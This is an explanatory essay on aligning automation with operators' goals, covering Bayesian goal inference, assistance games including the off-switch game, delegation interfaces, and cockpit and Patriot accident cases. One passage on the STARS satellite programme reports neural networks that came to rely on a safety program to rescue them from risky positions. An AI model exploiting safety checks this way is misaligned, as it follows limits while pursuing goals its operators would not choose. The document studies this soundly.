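Whether the machine should help depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on how likely it is to be right. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* gives a rule for LookOut, a program that estimated whether someone reading an email wanted to make an appointment. The program compared the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing. Suppose that in the cockpit unwanted help is ten times as harmful as failing to give wanted help. If p is the probability of a go-around, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − p) from acting and p from waiting. The two are equal when p is 10/11, or about 0.91.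 At 0.64, the expected harm is 3.6 from acting and 0.64 from waiting, so the machine should not act yet.

The machine could also ask what the pilot intends. Horvitz observes that a question is usually less harmful than unwanted action but less useful than immediate help the person wants. Suppose the harm of a question is 0.2 if the pilot is going around, because it delays the help, and 0.5 if the pilot is landing, because it is a distraction. The expected harm of asking is then about 0.31, lower than that of waiting. If the pilot is so busy that a question would be as harmful as no help, the machine should stay silent.

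If 90 per cent of pilots who are going around raise the landing gear within the next ten seconds, compared with 1 per cent of those still intending to land, then seeing the gear come up raises the probability of a go-around from 0.64 to about 0.994. That is high enough for the machine to act, even if it could ask the pilot instead. The option of asking raises the threshold for action to about 0.98, because below that level asking has a lower expected loss than acting.

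If ten seconds pass and the gear stays down, the probability of a go-around falls to about 0.15. The pilot's inaction can therefore be evidence too. But a pilot who is going around may have forgotten the gear, which is when a reminder would be useful. To distinguish that pilot from one who is landing, the machine needs other evidence, such as a steady climb away from the runway.

### When the list of goals is wrong or the goal changes

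The calculation can assign probability only to the goals on its list. A pilot escaping from windshear raises thrust and pitch, as in a go-around, but usually leaves the gear down until the danger has passed. If the list contained only landing and go-around, the machine would classify the escape as one or the other and might assign a high probability to a wrong goal.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a program that adds possible goals during the task. It suggests goals that fit what the person has done so far, then filters them with Bayes' rule. In one demonstration, someone spells a word by stacking lettered blocks. Placing "i" on "n" suggests "pink", but the person then puts "t" on "p", which does not fit that word. A cockpit system might similarly add an airport to its list of possible diversions after the pilot turned towards it. The system would still need enough knowledge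 of aviation to suggest the right airport.

People also make bad plans for achieving their goals. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who looks a limited distance ahead, carries out part of a plan and then plans again. In one of its puzzles, someone wants a blue gem behind locked doors but uses the first key too soon and can no longer reach it. The program still infers that the person wanted the blue gem. It tracks many combinations of goal and partial plan, and gives more weight to those that would have produced the observed actions. It occasionally brings back a discarded goal in case later actions make it plausible again. An associate with this ability could recognise that a pilot is attempting a go-around even if the pilot flies it badly.

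Another limitation of the basic formula in a cockpit is that it treats the goal as fixed while the actions accumulate. A pilot may intend to land for twenty minutes and then change plans in a second. If the machine multiplied the evidence from the whole descent, the probability of a landing would be so high that one change in thrust would hardly affect it. A hidden Markov model avoids this by allowing for a change of task before each new observation. In the example, the starting probability of 0.1 should be the chance that the pilot has decided to go around by that moment, however recently.

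Operators also have goals at several levels. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue test platform in which a person works with a ground robot and a drone supports them. The platform records the operator's decisions so that researchers can relate immediate actions to broader aims. The drone might need to infer both where the operator is steering and what the operator hopes to find there. The Bayesian part of the system is still under development.

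### What the machine may do with its estimate

A probability of 0.64 is high enough for some kinds of help but not for others. The threshold is the harm of wrong help divided by the combined harm of wrong help and missed help. Suppose that showing the go-around procedure on a spare screen when the pilot doesn't need it does half as much harm as failing to show it when the pilot does. The threshold is then one third, so the machine should show the procedure at 0.64, even though it should not yet touch the flight controls.

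Much of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate consisted of this kind of rearrangement. When the system estimated that the crew had switched from travelling to dealing with an enemy, it replaced route markings on the map with symbols for the threat, enlarged the relevant area and moved pop-up windows that would cover it. It estimated the crew's workload under each arrangement and penalised arrangements that the pilots would not expect. An unstable display could become an automation surprise, so switching to the best screen for the current task was not always worthwhile.

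A warning interrupts the operator more, but leaves the decision with them. An associate could warn that the autopilot's target does not fit the estimated goal, or that an expected action is missing. It might have warned the crew approaching Strasbourg that a descent of 3,300 feet per minute did not fit the published approach. Information about the approach they were flying would have been enough to detect the mismatch.

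The machine can also offer a plan, such as a new route or a safer position for the helicopter, and wait for approval. Horvitz recommends making the offer less specific when the estimate is uncertain. If LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and let the user choose. An associate that cannot determine where a pilot wants to divert could likewise show several suitable airports without entering a route to any of them.

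A machine needs the strongest evidence to act without approval, and however strong that evidence is, people must still decide whether it has the authority to act. In the Army's design, the pilots authorised the possible divisions of work in advance, and the associate could choose only among those. For example, they could reserve a report about the enemy for the copilot, let the associate prepare it for the copilot's approval, or let the associate send it on its own. Miller reports that the programme lacked the time and money to include this allocation of tasks in its 1998 simulation trials, so the trials concentrated on the displays.

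### Assistance games

In the methods described so far, the operator does the job while the machine watches. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two as partners who can each influence what the other does. Researchers now call their model an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, and both receive the same reward:

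R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the machine's action, and θ is what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates those probabilities as the person acts. The machine's purpose is always to increase the person's reward, and it should not adopt the person's desires as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should help that person get coffee without seeking any for itself.

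Because the person and the robot share the reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot that make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51.

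Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that this person preferred staples, but not by how much, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02 at first, but the robot learns more about their preferences and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

Similarly, a pilot who knew how an associate interpreted the controls might announce a go-around a moment earlier than the procedure required, so that the associate did not have to infer it from the thrust. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows why such signals matter, using the example of a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. Many of the early moves are consistent with both shapes, and a robot that sees only those moves typically loses confidence and does nothing. A person who understood this could start with a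 block that belonged to only one of the shapes.

Uncertainty can also give the machine a reason to leave the decision to the person. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it should proceed. With the costs from the go-around example and a 0.64 probability that the pilot wants the help, acting at once would leave the pilot worse off by 2.96 on average than doing nothing. Letting the pilot accept or refuse the help would give an average benefit of 0.64, provided the pilot decides correctly and has time to decide. A machine certain of the pilot's goal would gain nothing by consulting the pilot.

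High-risk work may call for more caution than the original model provides. In the office-supplies example, the robot's best final choice depends only on its average estimate of what the person wants. *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern, 2017) extends the model so that designers can give more weight to bad outcomes. It separates the risk that the machine has misunderstood the person from the risk in the environment, such as unpredictable traffic. A machine that planned for the average pilot might choose an action that most pilots would welcome but a few would find disastrous. The extended model can rule that action out, but most pilots would then get less help.

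Assistance games have been hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by proving that the machine can choose its best action from the current state and its current probabilities for θ, without the full history. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster method that also does not assume the person is perfectly rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) then applied the approach to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Its assistant can infer the structure of a roof from a player's first blocks and finish it while the player works elsewhere. Many actions in a cockpit, though, are harder to undo than a misplaced block in Minecraft.

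The best solutions also assume that the person and the machine have coordinated their strategies before they start. A pilot must know how the machine will interpret a signal to send a useful one. The machine can interpret that signal correctly only if its model of the pilot allows for the pilot trying to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow an agreed strategy, but suggest their theory could help train people to be better teachers.

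## The case for machines that show their goals and take stated ones

People who hold the third position think machines should show their targets and let operators state their goals. They agree that automation has too little information about its operator's purpose, but they do not want it to infer that purpose from thrust settings and button presses. A pilot who wants to go around could instead tell the machine directly.

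Their view is compatible with Billings's principle, reproduced in *issues concerning human centered* (2017), that people and machines must know each other's intentions. A machine could learn a person's intentions from an instruction as well as by inference.

### Seeing what the machine is doing and changing it

Woods and Sarter argue that automation should be a "team player". Pilots asked what the autopilot was doing, what it would do next and how to stop it, and these questions showed Woods and Sarter what was missing. A good colleague would answer some of them before anyone asked. If ice builds up on one wing, for example, the autopilot can compensate for the growing imbalance without any sign of difficulty until it nears the limit of its authority. The crew then takes over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to control. A co-pilot flying by hand would have mentioned that keeping the wings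 level was taking increasing effort.

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names two properties that designers must build in from the beginning. Observability is how well the operator can see what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Directability is how easily the operator can redirect the machine while it is working.

Woods and Sarter measure a machine's observability by how much mental work it takes to get meaning out of its data, so putting the data on a screen is not enough. They judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for. The Strasbourg cockpit failed that test because a crew that suspected nothing had no reason to study the mode or the "-33". Woods and Sarter thought that telling pilots to look harder at the mode indications, or to call out changes, was generally ineffective. They wanted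 displays that highlight changes, show what should happen next and when, and let a pilot spot an abnormal pattern at a glance. The moving map already does this for the horizontal route. A similar picture of the vertical path is harder to design, but a line dropping far below the published approach would have been much easier to notice than two digits.

Extra feedback can also do harm. A sound that played whenever the autopilot adjusted the trim would soon become a nuisance, and alarms with a fixed threshold tend to go off too early or too late. Woods and Sarter prefer a warning that builds in stages as the automation approaches its limits. They also advise against adding a new indication for each problem, because the extra data makes it harder for the crew to find the part that matters.

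Designers usually make a machine directable by letting the operator switch it off and take over. Woods and Sarter compare this to a colleague who says only "either you do it or I'll do it". Operators who leave the machine in charge cannot contribute what they know, and those who take over lose its help just as the situation is getting worse. Woods and Sarter want operators to be able to fix one part of a plan in detail, or make a broad correction and leave the rest to the machine.

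Altitude capture is a small example of what goes wrong when a machine doesn't show its goals and take stated ones. An autopilot that accepted a new altitude at any point in the manoeuvre would have prevented the pilot's surprise without inferring anything about the pilot.

### Calling a play

A delegation interface lets the operator state goals, plans or limits and leaves the machine to fill in the details. Christopher Miller, who had described the Army's helicopter associate, developed one called Playbook for people who supervise drones and robots. It is modeled on the book of set plays that a sports team learns. When a coach calls a play by name, the players already know its purpose and roughly how to carry it out, and they decide the details on the field.

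Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes five ways of delegating, each of which places a different duty on the machine. An operator can combine them.

| The operator gives | Example | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Put this airfield out of action | Reach that state by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| A plan | Fly an "airfield denial" mission | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
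| A prohibition | Do not fly through this valley | Avoid it if possible, or report that it cannot |
| A requirement | Use this rendezvous point | Include it if possible, or report that it cannot |
| A policy | Saving fuel matters more than arriving early | Choose the options that best fit the stated values |

In a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft, the operator starts by choosing one of three plays, such as airfield denial. The software uses a chart of tasks it shares with the operator to work out that this play needs a flight to the area, an attack and a flight out, and perhaps an attack on air defences too. The operator must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, mostly by clicking on a map. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" to let the planning program choose the aircraft, the routes and the remaining steps. Miller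 reports that as few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

An operator who cares about the details can go further down the chart. For the flight to the area, for example, the operator can decide whether the aircraft fly in formation or spread out, and can limit their altitude after takeoff. The planner checks whether a plan is possible within these instructions and reports if it is not, such as when the target is too far away for the fuel on board.

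The difference between a goal and a plan matters a great deal for goal alignment. A machine with a goal has to look for another way if the first stops working, while a machine with only a plan carries on even if the plan no longer achieves what the operator wanted. The Playbook prototypes accepted plans and requirements but not goals, so in that respect they were closer to a very capable autopilot than to a machine that holds its operator's goal. Miller thought the design could also handle goals and prohibitions, but goals would need a different chart that recorded the purpose of each task as well as its steps.

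Policies are for operators who cannot foresee the choices the machine will face. Miller's team built a policy system that allocates battlefield radio capacity according to a commander's priorities. The commander assigns a value to each kind of outcome, and the software adds up the values for every option. Suppose a commander awards 10 points for arriving on time and deducts 4 for using reserve fuel and 20 for crossing a defended area. A punctual route that uses the reserve scores 6, a late one that saves it scores 0, and a punctual one across the defended area scores −10. The machine takes the first route, though the commander never considered any of the three. If fuel becomes scarce an hour later and nobody changes the values, the machine will still choose the route that uses the reserve.

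The operator must also decide how freely the machine may act on an instruction. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) lists seven levels of authority. At the top level, the machine acts without reporting. At the next five levels, in descending order, it acts and reports, acts unless the operator overrides it, waits for approval, recommends a plan, or comments on the operator's plan. At the lowest level, it has no authority. The level can vary within one mission, so a drone might need approval to take off, fly to the target on its own, and only recommend how to photograph it.

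Delegation also helps settle what the machine should display. In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) points out that an operator who had to follow everything the automation was doing would save no work by using it. Once the operator has given an instruction, they mainly need to know whether the machine is doing what it agreed to do. Miller's example is an anaesthetist who supervises several colleagues at once. The anaesthetist wants to review each plan at the start and hear occasional updates, and expects an interruption only when something departs significantly from the plan.

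### What an instruction leaves out

Nobody can put everything they want into an instruction. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The captain never has to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players, even though this might help the play succeed. The players share a large body of unstated rules, priorities and conventions, which Miller calls a "backplane". An instruction that covered all of it would be a computer program, and its author would have to foresee every way things might go wrong.

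Many drones already have some of this background built in. They return to a set point if they lose their radio link, and issue an alert when they have just enough fuel to get home. Miller wants designers to connect such rules to the plays, so that a drone warns its operator before starting a play that would use up the fuel it needs to return. If an order is likely to destroy the drone, the drone should likewise check that the operator meant to give it.

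A machine that takes stated goals still has to infer what its operator would want when an instruction no longer works. Similarly, a quarterback who cannot make the pass may run with the ball instead, which is no longer the play the captain called but still gains ground. The machine's task is easier than an associate system's because it starts from a stated purpose and only has to fill in what is missing. But it still has to work out the operator's intent, and Miller concedes that building a full and consistent set of background knowledge into a machine is about as hard as giving it common sense. The mix of stated instructions and unstated assumptions can also produce behaviour that the operator does not expect.

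Miller holds the person who gave a mistaken instruction responsible for it. The subordinate may help by noticing the mistake, but has no duty to. That is a reasonable way to apportion blame, but it would have done nothing about the mistaken entry at Strasbourg. A delegation interface might have helped there because of the kind of instruction it accepts. A crew that could select "fly the published approach to runway 05" would have had no reason to enter a bare "33", and the machine could have checked any later change to the rate of descent against the published path. The crew could still have selected the wrong approach, but its name would have been easier to recognise as wrong.

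### What the experiments found

The main test of Playbook used a simulated game of capture the flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which people supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Participants directed their robots by calling automated plays, setting waypoints manually, or combining the two. The researchers concluded that the delegation interface improved performance.

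Two years later, Parasuraman co-wrote a more guarded assessment with Freedy, Weltman and others (2007), *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*. They described the game as relatively simple and its results as a partial validation, and noted that there was little research on people supervising unmanned vehicles. They wanted trials in realistic military scenarios before anyone used such an interface in the field. They worried that it might raise the operator's workload or distribute it badly, and that switching between tasks might take too long. The game also measured how well people and robots performed together, which is only indirect evidence about goals. A team can win more often because its robots need less attention, whether or not the robots ever pursue something the operator does not want.

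Researchers have tested observability more widely, usually calling it transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments from safety-critical fields, about half of them military. Each experiment compared displays that revealed more about the automation, such as its reasons, predictions or uncertainty, with displays that revealed less.

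The benefits depended on what the participants had to do. In six experiments they judged proposals from the machine, and those who saw more of its reasoning were generally better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, with no increase in workload. In five they supervised the automation and intervened when necessary, and more information tended to help too. In the other six they only watched, and the results were unclear, partly because the researchers had little performance to measure. Across all 17 experiments, only two found that transparency increased workload.

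Results from Skraaning and Jamieson run against this trend. They carried out three experiments with licensed operators of nuclear power plants. In the first two, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, and the operators responded faster, detected more problems and reported less workload. In the third, an automated agent started up a whole plant from cold while separate displays listed its past and current activities. The extra displays did not help operators deal with upsets, and the operators became worse at detecting when the plant departed from its expected behaviour. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been unable to watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the new displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. This is a serious challenge to the third position, because operators would most need to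 see a machine's goals when it pursues a long task by itself.

The evidence has two other weaknesses. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people with no expertise in the job, and of the four that used experts, two studied car drivers. The reviewers also found no experiment that tested the field's only model combining observability with directability. The review therefore supports showing people what a machine is doing, but it cannot establish how much they gain from being able to redirect it.

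### Advice that pilots liked too much

A machine can also show the operator what is possible and leave the choice of goal and method alone. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, compared this approach with direct advice in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Eight helicopter pilots, with about 1,500 flight hours on average, had to fly to a series of targets by the shortest route that avoided bad weather. Each pilot used three displays:

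- The baseline display was a map with the helicopter, the targets, the bad weather and a direct line to each target.
- The advisory display added the best route that the software could find.
- The constraint-based display instead shaded every place where the pilot could safely make a turn, with ellipses to show how many extra kilometres each turning point would cost.

The software considered only routes with a single turn. The researchers created two situations that it could not handle. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns. In the other, the software ignored new bad weather that appeared on the map, so the advisory display drew a route straight through it. Each pilot faced both situations with every display, for a total of 16 decisions per display.

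The pilots chose the best route in 6 of the 16 cases with the advisory display and in 14 with each of the other two. The difference was clearest for the gap between the storms, which all eight pilots found with the baseline display, seven with the constraint-based one, and only two with the advisory display. When new weather appeared, half of the pilots with the advisory display went round it on the longer side, as the faulty route had suggested, although they could see that the route was wrong. This second difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

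The software and the pilots had nearly the same aim, but the software looked for the best route with one turn, while the pilots wanted the best route of any kind. In ordinary conditions the difference hardly mattered, and the advice helped pilots judge whether they had enough fuel for the whole course. On the course without new weather, they never overestimated their range with the advisory display, but overestimated it four times with the baseline display and five times with the constraint-based one.

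The pilots preferred the advisory display overall and still rated it highly when new weather had made its advice wrong. Many did not realise that they had missed a better route. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays. Friesen and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat convenience as evidence of good support.

The experiment is stronger evidence against giving a single answer than for displaying constraints. The constraint-based display did no better than a plain map, and some pilots found it hard to learn and too much work to use. With eight pilots, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. But it does cast doubt on the common practice of judging these systems by asking operators which one they like.

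### A dashboard for satellites

Engineers on a recent US Air Force programme had to choose between inferring the operator's goals and asking for them. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes STARS, a three-year project to develop satellites that could manoeuvre around another spacecraft and inspect it. The engineers train a neural network to steer the satellite by rewarding it for good results in simulation. A separate program checks each command before the thrusters fire and changes any that would break a safety limit, such as the minimum distance from the other spacecraft.

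Li and colleagues tested teams of people and AI agents in a cooperative game. Agents that recognised their partner's role, and noticed when it changed, performed better than agents that kept to one role or switched at random. Hobbs and colleagues knew of this evidence for inference and wanted the same alignment between person and machine, but they chose a "directability dashboard" over an agent that would have to learn the operator's policies. On the dashboard, the operator can drag the safety limits into order of priority, change their values and switch some of them off. The operator can also state a preference for saving time or fuel, then choose among several predicted flight paths or substitute a manual plan. A timeline is meant to show when the safety program intervened and why.

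Goals were harder to adjust than limits. The team had hoped to let operators change the relative importance of fuel, inspection and safety during a mission. It trained networks that could follow such changes in simulation, but the method was not mature enough to build into the interface. Operators would instead choose a network that engineers had already trained to be, for example, more economical or more aggressive. They would then have few ways to direct it other than overriding it with scripted commands.

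Limits are also a poor substitute for goals, as the team's training experiments illustrate. Networks trained with the safety program running came to depend on it to get them out of risky positions, unless the engineers penalised them each time it stepped in. A network can thus stay within every limit the operator has set and still pursue a goal the operator would not choose. STARS shows that engineers can build a machine that accepts stated limits, but the team left studies of how well operators can use the dashboard to future work.

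### When there is no time to give instructions

All of these interfaces require the operator's attention, which is scarce in an emergency. Woods and Sarter call this pattern the escalation principle. As a situation becomes more unusual, faster or more dangerous, people have more to monitor, work out and tell one another. Any work that a machine adds, including instructing it or reading its displays, therefore tends to come when people are least able to take it on.

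Supporters reply that most of the instructing can happen beforehand. Calling a play is fast because its meaning is already set, though Miller accepts that more detailed instructions take longer and that reviewing a plan takes longer still. Many airliners already have something like a play for the go-around. The pilot presses a switch on the thrust levers, and the automation changes its guidance from landing to climbing away. With one press, the pilot tells the machine what the associate in the earlier example had to infer from thrust, pitch and landing gear, and leaves far less doubt.

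This speed depends on somebody foreseeing the emergency and writing a play for it, and on the crew practising until they can remember the right play under pressure. Delegation therefore needs training, much as mode logic does. A policy can cover events that nobody has foreseen, but it records what the operator wanted when they wrote it.

Operators could also authorize the machine to act first while keeping the right to override it. Miller warns that a person may not be able to intervene in time, and that a late intervention could make the system unstable. He regards this as a problem that his design does not solve and that should be studied in experiments with people.

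Even a perfect interface depends on the operator realising that there is something to tell the machine, and the Strasbourg crew did not realise it. A machine that relied entirely on stated goals would have kept descending, just as the autopilot did, unless a clearer display had alerted the crew.

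## What accidents show about knowledge and design

Investigators were never certain how the wrong target got into the autopilot at Strasbourg, so the crash doesn't show whether better-trained pilots would have caught it. They learned more about three later cases, including what the operators had and had not learned in training. For each case, one can ask what the operators needed to know, whether training could have taught it, and whether knowing it would have been enough.

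### An autothrottle in the wrong phase of flight

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The captain was instructing a first officer who was new to the airline, and a third pilot was there to point out anything they missed. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

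The crew wanted to follow the glide path, a radio signal that leads down to the runway, at a speed they had set on the control panel. The right autopilot was steering the aircraft, and the autothrottle was supposed to hold the speed. But the autothrottle got its height above the ground from the left radio altimeter, which read minus 8 feet as the aircraft left 2,000 feet. With that reading and the flaps extended, the autothrottle entered "retard flare", a mode for the last 27 feet of a landing. In this mode it closes the throttles and stops holding the selected speed. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which worked, so it stayed on the glide path and raised the nose further as the aircraft slowed.

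The pilots had correctly entered the speed they wanted, but one part of the automation was landing the aircraft while another was still flying the approach.

According to Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, the automation did what the crew would have expected for 70 seconds. The controller had turned the aircraft towards the runway so close in that it was above the glide path, and the crew had to descend and slow down together, which called for idle thrust anyway. The display showed a new mode, "RETARD", but the 737 used the same word for an ordinary descent mode that leads back to protection against low speed. The airline's manual told pilots to call out mode changes, but reading this one aloud would not have told them which of the two modes they were in. A pilot who knew the system very well might still have wondered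 why the display did not show the usual speed mode.

After that, the pilots had to notice that the thrust had not increased, as it should have, when the aircraft reached its landing speed of 144 knots. The aircraft slowed below that speed at 750 feet, while the crew was working through a late landing checklist. The stall warning came 24 seconds later, at 460 feet.

The crew knew that the left altimeter was faulty. It had set off false landing gear warnings during the descent, and the captain had said "radio altimeter" after one of them. They had no way of knowing that the fault mattered to the autothrottle, because Boeing's manuals and courses for pilots never mentioned the connection. Dekker argues that the manuals even suggested that a crew using the right-hand autopilot and its computer had isolated the problem. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, and the airline's training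 at least matched the industry standard. Dekker concludes that nothing had prepared a 737 crew to understand what was happening.

The existing training did not tell crews that a faulty radio altimeter could make the autothrottle reduce thrust for landing too early, though Boeing knew this and one sentence would have been enough to explain it. In 2004 the company added a warning to a guide that crews consult before departure, telling them not to use the associated autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was already out of order. In the same year its safety review board discussed two flights on which the autothrottle had entered retard flare at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After simulator tests and a statistical analysis, Boeing decided that pilots had enough warning to recover, and it did not alert them to the problem. A crew that knew of the connection could have switched off the autothrottle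 and set the thrust by hand, provided someone remembered it on a busy approach.

Other failures on the flight had less to do with obscure knowledge. The airline required crews to abandon an approach in poor visibility if they had not finished preparing the aircraft by 1,000 feet, but the captain continued the approach. When the stall warning sounded, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward within a second. The captain then took control, the first officer apparently let go, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full thrust. In simulator tests, a crew that applied full thrust at once could save the aircraft. The captain had probably last practised this recovery when he qualified on the 737 about 13 years earlier, because the rules did not require airlines to repeat the training.

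The Dutch Safety Board wanted more reliable altimeters, an autothrottle that did not respond to false heights, and an assessment of whether crews should get an audible low-speed warning. It also wanted pilots to practise stall recovery regularly. Boeing's immediate advice to crews was to monitor their instruments carefully. Dekker objected that telling pilots to "stare harder" at a machine contradicted decades of research and would still let one faulty instrument cause the same sequence of events.

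### Two 737 MAX crews, one of them forewarned

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes come closer to testing how much it helps pilots to know about the automation. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both, a faulty sensor caused the MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. By the second, pilots had received guidance on how to disable it.

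Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like the previous 737. The MCAS software imitated the older aircraft's behaviour by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail that sets how far the nose points up or down. It operated only with the flaps retracted and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. As long as that sensor indicated a dangerously steep angle, MCAS could start again five seconds after it stopped.

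On the Lion Air flight, the pilots wanted to keep climbing, work out what was wrong and return to the airport. The captain's control column began to shake at liftoff, which normally warns of a stall, and kept shaking. Alerts also warned that the left and right instruments showed different altitudes and airspeeds. The crew then raised the flaps, following normal procedure, which allowed MCAS to activate. The captain countered 21 nose-down pushes from MCAS with the trim switch under his thumb. This kept the aircraft flying safely, but he never mentioned it. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

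A familiar defence against an autopilot that wrongly trims the nose down is to pull back on the control column, which trips a switch under the floor and stops the trim motor. Boeing disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was supposed to act while a pilot was pulling back. Pulling back therefore did not stop the motor when MCAS was driving it. A pilot could not tell which system was moving the stabiliser, so behaviour that the designers could predict exactly looked random to the pilots. Barshi and colleagues classify this problem as a kind of mode error.

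The Lion Air crew lacked knowledge that Boeing could have given them. That knowledge might not have saved them, because the captain found an effective response without it and the pilots also struggled with things they had been taught. The first officer had trouble finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and there is no evidence that the crew completed it. Barshi and colleagues think fear and the constant shaking probably made it harder for the pilots to reason through the problem.

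The Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had reviewed the procedure for disabling it, which was to switch off the electric trim and move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. But the aircraft was flying too fast for the wheel to move the stabiliser against the force of the air on the tail. The only other way to move it was to turn the electric trim back on, which also turned MCAS back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

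Here, the crew's knowledge helped them identify the cause, but they still lacked the strength to turn the wheel. The comparison is limited because it involves different pilots on different flights, and reading guidance is not the same as practising a procedure in a simulator with the column shaking. The wheel is also easier to turn at lower speeds, so a crew that had switched off the trim sooner might have regained control. Better training could have made that more likely, but pilots would still have had to diagnose the fault quickly among several misleading alarms, even though the aircraft carried a second sensor that the software could have checked.

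Barshi and colleagues recommend looking for such traps during design. Engineers would write out how the machine behaves and how a pilot would understand it from the displays and manuals, then search for places where the pilot could not predict what the machine would do next. The remedy might be a prominent mode indication, an alert or better education. They worked out their example after the crashes, when they already knew which switch to examine, so it does not show that the method would have found the problem beforehand.

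### Patriot crews who did what they were trained to do

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator. The Register (2004) reported that a Patriot also killed Nathan White, a US pilot returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado.

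The battery's crew wanted to protect troops from ballistic missiles and themselves from anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight profile and by whether they answered an electronic request for identification. As the Tornado descended towards its base, its profile matched that of an anti-radiation missile. Its encrypted identification system had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

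According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry described the crew as fully trained, but their training covered generic threats and paid little attention to false alarms or the particular threats from Iraq. FlightGlobal called the operators newly trained. Both descriptions can be true, since people can finish a course without much experience. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but more of the same training might only have made them fire sooner.

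A different course could have taught the Patriot operators why they should have some doubt about the symbol. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been based on what Iraq was known to have. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research in which operators distrusted a machine with a systematic fault until they understood the fault's pattern and learned to work around it. Patriot operators who had practised with aircraft that looked like missiles might have learned to do the same. They would still have had to weigh the chance of killing an ally against the chance of dying themselves, without the radio codes and wider picture that would have helped them decide.

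The army could not simply remove the automation, because ballistic missiles approach too fast for people to do everything by hand. Hawley and colleagues attribute the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft to misclassified objects, but they also report that the system successfully engaged ballistic missiles in its automatic mode while operators monitored it.

The Patriot case also shows a limit of machines that infer what their operators want. The crew wanted to destroy incoming missiles and spare friendly aircraft. A computer that knew this goal perfectly would still have displayed the wrong symbol, because it had misidentified the Tornado.

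The British recommendations dealt largely with the aircraft and the management of airspace. The inquiry asked for research into failures of the Tornado's identification system and for closer coordination between planners and operators. The senior officer who reviewed its work also recommended a check of the system after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every way it could fail. British liaison officers were to follow up on what the Americans did about their part in the accident.

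### Strong, silent and wrong

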